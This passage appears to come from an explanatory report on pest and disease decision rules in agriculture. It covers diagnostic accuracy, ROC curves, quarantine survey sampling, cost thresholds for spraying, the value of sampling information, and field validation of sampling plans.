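When a pest is rare, even a good test may leave the diagnosis uncertain. Suppose 100 of 1,000 fields need treatment, and a test has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. It correctly identifies 90 of the 100, but also gives a positive result for 90 of the other 900. A positive result therefore raises the probability that a field needs treatment from 10% to only 50%. Yuen and Mila, in *Are Bayesian approaches useful in plant pathology?*, take this example from a 2002 paper by Yuen and Hughes. They add that if 90% of fields need treatment, a negative result from the same test lowers the probability only to 50%.

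The same test can therefore be useful in one region and nearly useless in another. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a test with a positive likelihood ratio of 5.3 and a negative one of 0.2, and consider using it where 5%, 36% or 85% of crops need treatment. Bayes' rule gives these probabilities:

| Crops that need treatment | Probability after a positive result | Probability after a negative result |
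|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22% | 1% |
| 36% | 75% | 10% |
| 85% | 97% | 53% |

If the crop has a 36% chance of needing a spray before the result is known, the result should change the farmer's estimate a lot. At 5%, a farmer who was not planning to spray but did so after a positive result would still have a 78% chance of wasting the spray. At 85%, the crop would still be more likely than not to need the spray the farmer was planning, even after a negative result.

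*The application of decision theory in pest and disease management* concludes that prediction systems are generally impractical for pests that occur very rarely or very often. That conclusion is too broad for rare pests that do severe damage, because a 22% chance of such damage may justify a cheap treatment. This depends on the cost of treating unnecessarily and the cost of failing to treat when treatment is needed.

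For a rare pest, improving a test's specificity helps more than improving its sensitivity. Yuen points out that if specificity is 95%, a positive result can multiply the odds that a field needs treatment by at most 20, even if the test never misses a case. If one field in 1,000 needs treatment, a positive result from that test would raise the probability to about 2%.

Another option is to combine tests. If two tests each have a positive likelihood ratio of 9 and their errors are independent, two positive results multiply the odds by 81, which raises a prior probability of 10% to 90%. But having the same scout re-examine the same plant adds little, because the scout may misread the same spots again.

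### The ROC curve

Many forecasts produce a score instead of a yes or no, so their sensitivity and specificity depend on the cut-off the grower chooses. *Calibration and verification of risk algorithms using logistic regression* (Yuen, Twengström and Sigvald, 1996) examines a Swedish score for Sclerotinia stem rot, a fungal disease of oilseed rape. Growers have to spray while the crop is flowering, before they can see how bad the disease will be.

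The score added up points for eight risk factors, such as 30 for dense foliage and 20 for wet weather in June. The advice was not to spray below 60 points and to spray at 100 or more. Between those thresholds, it was uncertain whether to spray.

To test the score, the researchers asked growers in central Sweden to leave a plot unsprayed in each field between 1988 and 1991. At the end of each season, they checked 200 plants per plot and counted a field as needing treatment if more than 20% were diseased. Of the 267 fields, 36 needed it.

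A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how well a score separates the two groups of fields at every cut-off. For each cut-off, the researchers plotted the sensitivity (the share of the 36 fields that farmers would have correctly sprayed) against the false-alarm rate (the share of the other 231 that they would have sprayed needlessly). With a cut-off of zero, farmers spray every field, so both rates are 100%. With a cut-off above the highest score, they spray none, so both rates are zero. A useless score produces a straight diagonal line between these two points, because any cut-off catches the same share of both groups. The better the score, the more the curve bends towards the top left corner, where sensitivity is 100% and there are no false alarms.

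The area under the curve summarises this in one number, the probability that the test correctly distinguishes a randomly chosen case from a randomly chosen non-case (USDA ARS, *A Concise Introduction to Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve Analysis*). The area is 0.5 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one.

Yuen and colleagues then used logistic regression, a statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, to check whether each factor's points were justified. Whether the farmer had recently grown peas, which was worth five points, made no difference. A version with only five factors performed about as well as the original, even without a regional measure of the fungus that was expensive to collect.

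Some of the new weights look unreliable. A forecast of variable weather multiplied the odds of needing treatment by 16, compared with a high-pressure forecast, but a forecast of low pressure, which usually brings more rain, multiplied them by only 6. Severe disease in the previous oilseed crop multiplied the odds by 54, compared with none, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to over 800. Only 36 fields needed treatment, which is too few to estimate so many weights precisely.

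The researchers also tested the new version on the same fields they had used to calibrate it, which makes it look better than it is. They warned that the results had limited value for forecasting until someone repeated the test on other fields.

#### What the curve leaves out

An ROC curve treats the two groups of fields separately, so it doesn't depend on prevalence. This makes it a fair way to compare scores, but also means a good curve doesn't guarantee a useful prediction. Hughes, Kopetzky and McRoberts (2020), in *Mutual Information as a Performance Measure for Binary Predictors*, recommend looking at predictive values alongside the curve, because these values change with prevalence.

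Hughes and colleagues compare two tests in a setting where 5% of crops need treatment. The first detects 83% of the crops that need treatment and gives false alarms in 16% of the others. The second detects only 39% but gives false alarms in just 1%. After a positive result, the probability that a crop needs treatment is 22% with the first test and 67% with the second. Similarly, raising the cut-off on a single score reduces false alarms but misses more crops that need treatment, so the best cut-off depends on the costs of the two errors.

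Each curve also applies to only one action threshold because, as Yuen notes, the curve changes when the economic injury level does. Suppose the price of rapeseed rose and treatment became worthwhile at 15% diseased plants instead of 20%. Some of the 231 fields would then move into the group that needed treatment, and the researchers would have to recalculate both error rates at every cut-off.

### Surveys where one find is enough

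Authorities often act as soon as anyone finds a quarantine pest, which is one that governments try to keep out or eradicate before it spreads. A survey for such a pest only has to make it unlikely that an established population goes unnoticed.

If pests are scattered at random with an average of m per sample, the probability that n samples contain none is e^(−nm). Setting this equal to beta, the accepted chance of a miss, gives the number of samples:

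n = −ln(beta) / m

To have a 95% chance of finding a pest that averages 0.1 per sample, an inspector needs −ln(0.05) / 0.1, or about 30 samples. Clumping raises the number of samples needed, because more of them will be empty. If the counts follow a negative binomial distribution with a k of 0.1, the inspector needs 44.

#### Missed pests

The formula assumes that the inspector notices every pest in the sample. If the inspector notices only half of them, the effective density is halved and the number of samples doubles to 60. In general, the inspector has to divide by the sensitivity:

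n = −ln(beta) / (Se × m)

*Assessing delimiting strategies to identify the infested zones of quarantine plant pests* (2025) uses a more exact version for a limited number of trees, from a tool developed by the European Food Safety Authority. The study required a 95% chance of detection if at least 1% of the trees were infected, and tested several sensitivities, including 50% and 20%. For an area with 10,000 trees, its formula gives a sample of 294 trees if inspection is perfect, 589 if sensitivity is 50%, and 1,475 if it is 20%.

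This assumes that each infected tree is equally likely to be detected. If some infected trees show no symptoms yet, inspecting more trees won't reveal those infections, and if the whole outbreak is recent, the survey may miss it however large the sample.

*Invasive species eradication* explains that a survey's sensitivity differs from the probability that the pest is absent, and that Bayes' rule connects the two. Suppose a survey has a 95% chance of finding the pest if it is there and never gives a false alarm. If the pest had a 50% chance of being present beforehand, finding nothing makes its absence about 95% certain. If that chance was 90%, perhaps because an eradication campaign had only just started, its absence is only 69% certain.

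#### False finds

*Epidemiologically-based strategies for the detection of emerging plant pathogens* (2022) notes that a single positive proves the pathogen is present only if the method never gives false positives. Suppose an inspector wrongly reports 1 in 100 uninfected samples as infected. In an area without the pathogen, a survey of 30 samples will produce at least one false positive 26% of the time. If the pathogen had a 1% chance of being present before the survey, one or more positives raise that chance only to about 4%.

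Inspecting more trees to make up for poor sensitivity also increases the risk of a false find. The table shows this for the example of 10,000 trees, with an inspector who wrongly reports only one healthy tree in 1,000.

| Sensitivity | Trees to inspect | Chance of a false find in a clean area |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 294 | 25% |
| 50% | 589 | 45% |
| 20% | 1,475 | 77% |

The simplest remedy is to confirm each find with a more specific test, such as a laboratory examination, before acting. This is cheap because the laboratory examines only the finds. It works well as long as the laboratory doesn't mistake the same lookalike for the pest. If the laboratory test's sensitivity is below 100%, it will also reject some genuine finds, so the survey may need a larger sample.

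If no confirmatory test exists, investigators can require more than one positive result before concluding that the disease is present. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (2021) describes Cameron and Baldock's method for calculating how many positive results to allow before concluding that the disease is present above a chosen level.

False reports make a survey much less powerful. Suppose an inspector checks 300 trees, notices half of the infected ones, and wrongly reports 1% of the healthy ones. In a clean area, the inspector will report about three trees on average. If the authorities act only after seven or more reports, they will act in a clean area about 3% of the time, and they will fail to act about 11% of the time in an area where 5% of trees are infected. If the inspector made no false reports, the authorities could act on a single report and would miss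 such an outbreak less than once in 1,000 surveys.

### When the reference diagnosis is also wrong

Measuring a scout's sensitivity and specificity requires knowing which plants are really diseased. The error rates in the French earthworm study, for example, are only as accurate as the experts who rechecked the worms. The stem rot study relied on 200 plants per plot. If 22% of the plants in a plot were diseased, a random sample of 200 would put the field in the wrong group about 28% of the time.

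Errors in the reference test can make a good test look poor. Suppose 100 of 1,000 plants are diseased, and a scout with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% inspects them all. The reference is a laboratory test that is right 95% of the time for both diseased and healthy plants, and its errors are unrelated to the scout's. The laboratory calls 140 plants diseased, of which 95 are diseased and 45 are healthy. The scout reports about 90 of the 140, so the scout's sensitivity appears to be 64% instead of 90%. The apparent specificity barely changes. Even a scout who never made a mistake would appear to miss the laboratory's 45 false positives.

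If the scout and the reference make the same mistakes, the bias reverses and the comparison overstates the scout's accuracy. An expert who learned from the same field guide may confuse the same two species and so confirm the scout's misidentifications.

#### Estimating accuracy without a perfect reference

Researchers can sometimes estimate the accuracy of two imperfect tests without knowing the true state of any plant. Suppose two inspectors examine the same plants at two sites, one with more disease than the other. At each site, they can both report a plant as diseased, both pass it, or disagree in either direction. The shares of these four outcomes add up to 100%, so each site provides three independent figures, six in total. There are also six unknowns: each inspector's sensitivity and specificity, and the prevalence at each site.

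The calculation works only if each inspector is equally accurate at both sites and the two inspectors' errors are independent. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (2012) covers methods for this situation.

*Unlocking plant health survey data* (2025) applies the idea to people who inspect trees. Using data from surveys of acute oak decline, the researchers simulated 25 surveyors who each inspected 80, 100 or 120 trees for two symptoms at a site with more disease and a site with less. They then used a Bayesian model to estimate the sensitivity and specificity of each surveyor and of the group. The model's inputs did not include which trees were diseased, only which site had the higher prevalence.

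This is more practical than sending an expert to check every tree, but the assumption of independent errors is a weak point. If most surveyors mistake the same harmless bark damage for a symptom, they will agree, and a model that assumes independence will tend to count those trees as diseased. Adding surveyors with the same training would strengthen the wrong conclusion. A laboratory test on even a small random sample of the trees could reveal the mistake, because it does not rely on the appearance of the bark.

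When no better test is available, Edwards and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation over a range of plausible values for sensitivity and specificity. For the grower with a 10% action threshold, the corrected cut-off falls from 22.5% to 13.5% as specificity rises from 85% to 95%, with sensitivity held at 90%. If the scout reports 30% of plants as diseased, the grower should treat at any specificity in that range. If the scout reports 16%, the decision depends on the specificity, and checking some of the scout's reports is likely to help more than inspecting more plants.

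## Weighing the two errors, and whether a rule beats having none

The costs of false alarms and misses determine how likely a field must be to need treatment before a farmer should spray. They also determine whether using a rule is better than spraying every year or never spraying.

### The cost condition for acting

Fabre, Plantegenest and Yuen (2007) did this calculation for several crops in *Financial benefit of using crop protection decision rules over systematic spraying strategies*. They expressed every cost in kilograms of yield per hectare, so the cost of a spray is the amount of crop a farmer has to sell to pay for it.

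One of Fabre and colleagues' examples is Sclerotinia stem rot, the disease of oilseed rape that the Swedish points score was meant to predict. A fungicide treatment costs the equivalent of 155 kg of yield per hectare, and a field needs treatment if the disease would otherwise destroy at least that much. Untreated fields lose an average of 421 kg per hectare if they needed treatment and 21 kg if they didn't. Fabre and colleagues assume that the fungicide prevents the whole loss, so treating a field costs 155 kg per hectare whether or not it needed treatment.

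A false alarm therefore leaves the farmer 134 kg worse off, because spraying costs the equivalent of 155 kg and saves only 21 kg. A miss leaves the farmer 266 kg worse off, because the farmer loses 421 kg when spraying would have cost the equivalent of 155 kg. Since a miss is about twice as bad as a false alarm, the farmer should spray even if the field is somewhat more likely not to need it.

To find the exact point, let p be the probability that the field needs treatment. Leaving it unsprayed costs 421p + 21(1 − p) on average, or 21 + 400p. Spraying costs 155, which is less if p is above 134/400, or 0.335. In general, the farmer should act when

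p > c, where c = (treatment cost − loss if not needed) / (loss if needed − loss if not needed)

This fraction is the net treatment cost divided by the loss range. The table shows c, the relative treatment cost, for the examples Fabre and colleagues collected. All other figures are in kilograms per hectare.

| Crop and problem | Treatment cost | Loss if not needed | Loss if needed | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
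| Oilseed rape, Sclerotinia (cheaper fungicide) | 155 | 21 | 421 | 0.335 |
| Oilseed rape, Sclerotinia (dearer fungicide) | 218 | 55 | 512 | 0.36 |
| Sunflower, Phoma | 200 | 119 | 502 | 0.21 |
| Barley, yellow dwarf virus | 500 | 122 | 2,120 | 0.19 |
| Oats, frit fly | 200 | 50 | 700 | 0.23 |
| Wheat, grain aphid | 300 | 153 | 574 | 0.35 |

In every case, c is well below one half. The two Sclerotinia rows differ in more than the treatment cost because a more expensive fungicide also changes which fields need treatment. A field that would lose 180 kg needs the cheaper product but not the more expensive one.

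The condition also shows when a test result is useful. A recommendation from the eyespot rule moved the probability that a field needed treatment from 71% to either 74% or 65%. Only a farmer whose c lies between 0.65 and 0.74 would decide differently because of it.

### Comparing a rule with always or never spraying

A farmer who knows nothing about a particular field can use the prevalence as p. Always spraying is therefore cheaper than never spraying if prevalence is above c, and more expensive if it is below. A rule is worth using only if it costs less than the cheaper of these two policies.

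Suppose a rule for Sclerotinia has a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, and 30% of fields need treatment. Out of 1,000 fields, farmers following the rule spray 240 of the 300 that need it and miss 60. They also spray 140 of the 700 that don't need it and leave 560 alone. Spraying costs 155 kg per hectare. Unsprayed fields lose 421 kg per hectare if they needed treatment and 21 kg if they didn't. Spraying costs and losses together average about 96 kg per hectare across the 1,000 fields. The table gives the same calculation for other prevalences.

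| Fields that need treatment | Never spray | Always spray | Follow the rule | Perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 41 | 155 | 56 | 28 |
| 30% | 141 | 155 | 96 | 61 |
| 50% | 221 | 155 | 128 | 88 |
| 70% | 301 | 155 | 160 | 115 |

At 30%, the rule saves 45 kg per hectare compared with never spraying, which is more than half of what perfect knowledge would save. At 5%, farmers who follow it lose 15 kg per hectare compared with those who never spray. At 70%, they would do slightly better to spray every field.

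Predictive values explain both failures. At 5% prevalence, a positive result raises the probability that a field needs treatment to only 17%, which is still below c, so the farmer shouldn't spray. At 70% prevalence, a negative result lowers the probability to only 37%, which is still above c, so the farmer should spray. With these costs, the rule beats both fixed policies at prevalences between about 11% and 67%.

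### Moving the cut-off

The farmer in the low-prevalence region could also keep the rule but raise its cut-off. Suppose the farmer starts with a very high cut-off and lowers it a little at a time. Each step catches more fields that need treatment, saving 266 kg per hectare in each, but also adds false alarms that waste 134 kg each. The best cut-off is the point where the extra savings no longer exceed the extra waste.

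The ROC curve shows how much sensitivity the farmer gains at each step for a given increase in the false-alarm rate. This is the slope of the curve, and at the best cut-off

slope = [(1 − prevalence) / prevalence] × [c / (1 − c)]

The first term is the number of fields that don't need treatment for each one that does. The second is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss, here 134/266, or about 0.5.

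At 30% prevalence, the slope should be about 1.2. At 5%, it should be 9.6, so the farmer should accept another percentage point of false alarms only if it adds at least 9.6 points of sensitivity. ROC curves are usually that steep only near the bottom left corner, where the cut-off is high and the rule rarely recommends spraying.

The effect on costs depends on the shape of the curve. Fabre and colleagues used a symmetrical curve in their simulations. A curve of this kind that passes through the point where sensitivity and specificity are both 80% has an area of 0.87 under it. At 5% prevalence, the best cut-off on this curve detects only 24% of the fields that need treatment and gives false alarms in 2% of the others. The average cost is 40.3 kg per hectare, compared with 41 for never spraying. Moving the cut-off therefore stops the rule from doing harm, but the benefit is small.

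At 30% prevalence, the best cut-off has a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 82%, and lowers the average loss by less than 0.2 kg. A farmer who sets the cut-off slightly wrong therefore loses very little, as long as the prevalence estimate is roughly right.

### How much published rules can save

Fabre and colleagues found that published rules for plant diseases, including apple scab and fire blight, had areas under the ROC curve between 0.6 and 0.9. The areas rarely exceed 0.9 because the biology is uncertain, local weather data are often missing, and developers want rules that farmers find easy to use.

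In calculations for a wide range of crops, treatment costs and prevalences, the rules rarely reduced the average cost below 70% of the better fixed policy's cost, even with the best cut-off in each case. The Sclerotinia example at 30% prevalence, where the figure is 68%, is therefore unusually favourable.

The next table applies their formulas to Sclerotinia at a prevalence of 33.5%, where a rule helps most.

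| Area under the ROC curve | Cost compared with the better fixed policy |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 91% |
| 0.7 | 82% |
| 0.8 | 73% |
| 0.9 | 62% |
| 1.0 (perfect) | 43% |

Savings rise faster as accuracy approaches 100%, but the last improvements are also the hardest to make. Increasing the area from 0.6 to 0.7 reduces costs by nine percentage points, while increasing it from 0.9 to 1.0 reduces them by 19.

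The Food and Agriculture Organization uses a rule of thumb that farmers are unlikely to adopt an innovation unless it offers at least a two-to-one financial advantage. None of the simulated decision rules reached that ratio, even with an area of 0.9. Fabre and colleagues thought the rule of thumb might be a little pessimistic, but suggested that it could help explain why so few farmers use decision rules. They recommended that advisers advertise modest cost savings instead of promising large benefits.

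A rule saves the most when prevalence equals c, because the two fixed policies then cost the same and the farmer has no good default. A result may tell the farmer most about the field at a different prevalence. Hughes, McRoberts and Burnett (2015), in *Information graphs for binary predictors*, used entropy to measure how much a forecast reduces uncertainty. Entropy is highest when a crop has a 50% chance of needing treatment. In their example, where 36% of wheat crops needed protection from Fusarium head blight, the forecast removed a little over a third of the uncertainty. But entropy does not include costs. In the Sclerotinia example, the rule saves 53 kg per hectare when prevalence is 33.5% and only 27 kg when it is 50%, because at 50% always spraying is a fairly good policy.

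### What a sample is worth

These calculations treat the rule's advice as free, but someone has to collect the information. Binns and Nyrop describe how to check whether a sample is worth its cost:

1. List the possible pest densities and estimate how often each occurs over the long run.
2. Work out the cost of spraying and of not spraying at each density.
3. Average each cost over all densities. The lower average is the cost of the best policy without sampling.
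4. Use the operating characteristic curve to find how often the sampling plan leads to each decision at each density, and calculate the average cost of following it.
5. Average this cost over all densities and subtract it from the result of step 3. The difference is the value of sample information.
6. Subtract the cost of sampling. What remains is the net gain from sampling.

Suppose each mite per leaf costs an apple grower $10 a hectare in lost fruit, and a spray that prevents the whole loss costs $50 a hectare. Spraying then breaks even at five mites per leaf. The grower uses the 25-leaf rule from earlier sections to decide whether to spray.

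| True mean (mites per leaf) | Share of blocks | Cost without a spray | Cost with a spray | Chance the rule says not to spray | Average cost with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | $30 | $50 | 99% | $30.20 |
| 4 | 20% | $40 | $50 | 85% | $41.50 |
| 6 | 20% | $60 | $50 | 22% | $52.20 |
| 8 | 10% | $80 | $50 | 3% | $50.90 |

Averaged over all blocks, never spraying costs $43 a hectare and always spraying costs $50. Following the rule costs $38.93, so the sample information is worth $4.07. Perfect knowledge would be worth only $5, because most blocks are close enough to the threshold that a wrong decision does little harm.

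If each leaf costs 40 cents to pick and examine, and a block covers five hectares, a 25-leaf sample costs $2 a hectare and the net gain is $2.07. A 100-leaf sample would be worth about $4.80 a hectare but cost $8, so the grower would do better not to sample. The 25-leaf sample also loses money in a one-hectare block, where it costs $10 a hectare. With sequential sampling, the number of leaves depends on the density, so the grower has to average the sampling cost over all densities as well.

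Binns and Nyrop regretted that researchers had published many sampling plans but very few of these analyses. They thought that comparing growers with and without a rule directly in the field was mostly impractical, since it would require pairs of similar sites, enough repetition and a wide range of pest densities. Modelling is easier but still depends on field data about losses. Foster, Tollefson and colleagues collected such data for *Value of Adult Corn Rootworm (Coleoptera: Chrysomelidae) Population Estimates in Pest Management Decision Making* (1986). They counted adult beetles in 118 Iowa cornfields over three years, and in most of the fields they left plots without insecticide the following season and compared yields. Fabre and colleagues point out that ordinary pesticide trials also produce yields from treated and untreated plots.

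#### Information that never changes the decision

Even a perfect weed count is worth nothing if the farmer would make the same decision whatever the result. Pannell (1994), in *The Value of Information in Herbicide Decision Making for Weed Control*, studied this for ryegrass in Western Australian wheat. His simulated farmer either sprayed at the recommended rate or didn't spray, depending on weed density and the crop's likely yield. He used 76 years of rainfall records to simulate how the season might begin and end.

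When weeds averaged 400 per square metre, counting them was worth little, because the density was almost always high enough to justify spraying. Knowing how much rain had fallen before the spraying date was often worth much more, because in a dry year the crop might not produce enough for the herbicide to pay for itself. This was true even though rainfall gave only a rough idea of the eventual yield and Pannell assumed that weed counts were perfect. The best way for this farmer to improve the rule would be to take rainfall into account.

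### Objections to using average cost

#### Some growers fear a rare large loss

A 5% chance of losing 400 kg has the same average loss as a certain loss of 20 kg. A farmer with large debts may reasonably prefer the certain loss, since one disastrous year could end the business. *Extensive usage of insecticide and changing crop rotation patterns*, a study of South Dakota, describes how uncertainty about future infestations can lead farmers to spray preventively as insurance.

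Binns and Nyrop mention minimising the worst possible loss as an alternative. In the Sclerotinia example, that would mean always spraying, because the worst loss is then 155 kg instead of 421 kg. But the answer would be the same even if only one field in a million needed treatment, so this criterion is too crude for most decisions.

A more moderate approach is to give large losses extra weight. If a farmer considers a loss of 421 kg as bad as an ordinary loss of 842 kg, c falls from 0.335 to about 0.16. At 5% prevalence, a positive result raises the probability of need to 17%, so this farmer should spray after a positive result, while farmers who don't add this weight should not. *Integrating experience, evidence and expertise in the crop protection decision process* (Hughes and Burnett, 2015) discusses a similar idea from medicine, where doctors can estimate a patient's risk and let the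 patient's attitude to risk influence the treatment threshold.

However, fear of loss doesn't always favour spraying. Pannell found that spraying every year made farm income more variable, because the herbicide pays off mainly in good seasons and adds a cost in bad ones, when the farmer is already losing money. His most risk-averse farmers preferred never spraying to always spraying, even though never spraying earned less on average. Fabre and colleagues, by contrast, expected farmers who worry about risk to prefer fixed policies, and in their calculation always spraying costs the same every year.

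Those farmers also gained the most from information. Rainfall information was worth up to 11 Australian dollars a hectare to a highly risk-averse farmer using the threshold rule. When Pannell let farmers adjust the dose as well, full information was worth $6.10 a hectare to the most risk-averse and $0.76 to those who cared only about average profit. Lower risk accounted for $5.24 of the $6.10, which an analysis based on average profit would have missed.

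Economists disagree about whether pesticides generally reduce risk. Horowitz and Lichtenberg trace the conventional view that they do largely to a 1979 theoretical paper by Feder. *Are pesticides risk decreasing?* (Möhring, Bozzola and colleagues, 2020) suggests that studies may have disagreed because they measured pesticide use differently. In *The relationship between pesticides and risk in apple production*, Casati, Arata and colleagues (2026) found that, among 303 farms in northern Italy, those that spent more on pesticides had less risk of unusually low yields and revenue. But they warn that unmeasured factors could explain this association. For example, farms with more pests might spray more and also have less reliable harvests, which would hide some of the benefit of spraying.

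Even if pesticides do reduce risk, fear of loss may explain only a small part of their use. Bontemps, Bougherara and Nauges, in *Do Risk Preferences Really Matter?*, simulated crop farms typical of the United States and western Europe. In a standard model of risk aversion, risk accounted for less than 4% of optimal pesticide spending. In a model where farmers judge results against a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains, the share rose to as much as 19%. They also cite an earlier study of 496 French farms that put it at 7% to 12%. Average cost therefore seems a reasonable starting point for many crop farmers, but a poor guide for those who see anything less than a perfect harvest as a loss.

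The reference point may depend on the price of pesticides. *Why farmers consider pesticides the ultimate insurance* argues that when pesticides are cheap, farmers get used to a high level of protection and see anything less as an unacceptable risk. On this account, a tax would reduce spraying partly by changing what farmers regard as normal.

#### Other people bear some of the costs

An insecticide can kill bees that pollinate a neighbour's crop, and every spray gives resistant pests an advantage over susceptible ones. A regulator could add these harms to the treatment cost, which would raise both c and the injury level.

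If the harm from the Sclerotinia fungicide is equivalent to 60 kg per hectare, the treatment cost rises from 155 to 215 kg, and c rises to 0.485 if the groups of fields stay the same. Strictly, the regulator should also reclassify fields that would lose between 155 and 215 kg, since treating them is no longer worthwhile.

Fabre and colleagues note that governments can change c through pesticide taxes much more easily than they can change prevalence or the damage a disease does. A tax can make the rule more or less attractive, depending on prevalence. At a prevalence of 50%, with a tax of 60 kg per hectare, always spraying would cost 215 kg and following the rule 158 kg, which would raise the rule's saving over always spraying from 17% to 27%. At a prevalence of 30%, the same tax would halve the rule's saving over never spraying, from 45 to 22 kg.

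Binns and Nyrop argue that a sampling plan can be worthwhile even if its net gain to the grower is zero or slightly negative, provided that it appreciably reduces pesticide use or has some other benefit. But a rule can also increase pesticide use. At 30% prevalence, farmers who never sprayed for Sclerotinia would spray 38% of their fields if they adopted the rule. Their average costs would fall, but any harm to other people from spraying would increase.

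The harm from resistance is harder to estimate because it comes later and depends on what other farmers do. *Developing a decision‐making framework for insect pest management*, a study of the soybean aphid, explains that a farmer may have to pay for another spray if the first fails, and that alternative products are usually more expensive. But one farmer's restraint does little to prevent resistance if the neighbours keep spraying. Hughes and Burnett compare the problem to antibiotics, where treatment that suits each patient can make the drugs less effective for everyone. They think voluntary restraint will always be uneven, and that legal limits can help if they rest on evidence and don't restrict production too much. In the European Union, for example, product labels often limited how many times a season farmers could use fungicides of a particular type.

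A limit of this kind also raises c for the first spray in the farmer's own calculation. If the label allows two sprays a season, spraying on a false alarm in May may leave none for an outbreak in June, and c has to include that risk.

#### The prevalence may be unknown

The best cut-off depends on prevalence, which a farmer may know only roughly. Hughes and Burnett point out that Bayes' rule doesn't specify where the initial probability should come from. A regional average may not suit a particular valley, and a farm's own records may cover only a few seasons.

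A rough estimate of how often fields need treatment is often enough to decide whether to use the rule. Suppose a farmer's records show that 6 of 20 fields needed treatment for Sclerotinia, or 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 54%. The rule with 80% sensitivity and specificity beats both always spraying and never spraying throughout that range. If only 1 of the 20 fields had needed treatment, the interval would run from almost zero to 25%, and the farmer couldn't tell from the records whether the rule was better than never spraying.

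Researchers can also calculate how far an uncertain figure would have to move before the best choice changed. *To Spray or Not to Spray*, a study of the coffee berry borer in Hawaii, used this break-even analysis because the insect had only recently been discovered there and little was known about how its population changes.

Prevalence that varies from year to year causes a different problem. Suppose that 5% of fields need treatment in dry years and 55% in wet years, and that the two are equally common. Following the rule every year costs 96 kg per hectare on average, the same as with a steady 30%, but the rule loses money in dry years. If farmers could tell in time which kind of year it was, they could follow the rule only in wet years and reduce the average cost to about 89 kg. A perfect forecast of wet and dry years would therefore be worth about 7 kg per hectare, even if it gave no information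 about individual fields.

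## What field trials show

The savings calculated in the previous section depend on assumptions about how pests are distributed, how often a rule is wrong and how much damage an untreated outbreak does. Researchers test these assumptions in three ways.

The cheapest way to test a sampling plan is to simulate counts from a fitted distribution, such as the negative binomial, and record how often the plan leads to the right decision. This shows how well the plan would work if real pest counts followed that distribution, but not whether they do. A second method, resampling, uses real counts that the researchers did not use to design the plan. Neither method tests the action threshold. To test that, researchers need a field trial in which they spray some plots when pests reach the threshold and others on a schedule, then compare the number of sprays, the yield and the cost. Such trials are slow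 and expensive because each plot provides only one yield per season.

### Testing the sampling plan on real counts

Toninato, Burkness and Hutchison (2024), in *Spatial distribution and fixed-precision sequential sampling plans for Popillia japonica*, tested a sampling plan for the Japanese beetle, which eats raspberry leaves in Minnesota. They had 60 sets of counts from unsprayed raspberries, each listing the beetles on 16 to 60 one-metre lengths of row on a single date. They used 43 sets to estimate Taylor's power law and tested the plan on the other 17 and on 16 sets from sprayed plots. For each of these 33 sets, a resampling program published by Naranjo and Hutchison in 1997 drew lengths of row at random until the plan's stopping rule applied, and repeated this 500 times.

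The plan estimates beetle density instead of classifying it. A standard error of 25% of the mean, which is usually precise enough for pest management, required sampling an average of 15 lengths of row. Reducing the standard error to 10% required 106 lengths.

Resampling also showed that the plan was less precise than its formula implied. To achieve average errors of 25% and 10%, Toninato and colleagues had to enter 21% and 8% in the formula. Even then, the average error at the stricter setting ranged from below 5% in some data sets to above 18% in others. A simulation based on Taylor's law alone would not have shown this variation, because it would have assigned the same variance to all fields with the same density.

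Classifying a population as above or below a threshold takes much less work than estimating its density. Galvan, Burkness and Hutchison (2007), in *Enumerative and Binomial Sequential Sampling Plans for the Multicolored Asian Lady Beetle*, studied a beetle that taints wine when crushed with the grapes. Estimating its density with a standard error of 25% took 180 clusters of grapes on average, or about 39 minutes at 13 seconds per cluster. Recording only whether each cluster had a beetle, and then applying Wald's test, took 19 to 26 clusters, or about five minutes, and led to the right decision 83% to 96% of the time, depending on the threshold.

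Galvan and colleagues kept back 14 of their 49 data sets to test the estimation plans, but used all 49 both to develop and to test the classification plans. This reuse matters less because Wald's test for proportions doesn't need a fitted distribution. However, they also used the same data to work out that 0.2 beetles per cluster corresponds to 12% of clusters infested. They never tested that conversion, because they judged each decision by the share of clusters infested.

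Burkness and Hutchison (2009), in *Implementing Reduced-Risk Integrated Pest Management in Fresh-Market Cabbage*, used resampling as part of a wider programme for cabbage in Minnesota. Their counts of the cabbage looper, a leaf-eating caterpillar, came from experimental plots and commercial fields in 1998 and 1999. Their preferred plan had an action threshold of 10% of plants infested and used Wald's test to compare 5% with 15%, with alpha and beta both at 10%. More than 95% of its decisions were correct.

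The plan could make fewer errors than its nominal rates suggest because those rates apply at 5% and 15% infestation, and mistakes are rarer further from the threshold. The share of correct decisions therefore depends on infestation levels in the test fields as well as on the plan.

#### The pink bollworm test

Field trials can also show how long a sampling plan takes. In 1987, Stroschein, Beasley and colleagues tested a sequential plan for the pink bollworm, a cotton pest, in eight 40-acre fields in California's Palo Verde Valley (*Field Evaluation of a Sequential Sampling Plan for Pink Bollworm Eggs*, 1988). Scouts examined 25 to 100 cotton bolls per field on each date, averaging 46.75, compared with 160 under a fixed-size plan. Sampling took 16 minutes per field, a saving of about 70%.

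A field needed treatment if at least 6% of its bolls had eggs. In 156 comparisons, the plan's rate of wrongly advising against treatment averaged 6.4%. Ten errors in 156 would give that figure, so the rate is probably a share of all comparisons, not just those where the field needed treatment. If only 50 comparisons involved a field that needed treatment, ten errors would mean the plan missed 20% of them.

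Some of these errors may have been correct decisions if the researchers judged them against the 160-boll count, because that count is also subject to sampling noise. A field with eggs on 5% of bolls doesn't need treatment, but a random sample of 160 bolls would show eggs on 6% or more about 28% of the time.

None of these four studies compared yields or damage after following the plan's advice, so none tested the whole rule or could show whether the thresholds were right. Galvan and colleagues, for example, had to base most of their thresholds on suggestions from growers and wineries, because researchers had measured the level people can taste for only one grape variety.

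Resampling also treats every recorded count as correct and draws counts at random, so it can't detect misidentified pests or the bias of a scout who stays near the gate. It can't add information about parts of the field that nobody sampled. The raspberry plan needed 106 lengths of row for its stricter setting, but the unsprayed data sets had at most 60, so the program must have drawn some lengths more than once.

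### Comparing thresholds with scheduled sprays

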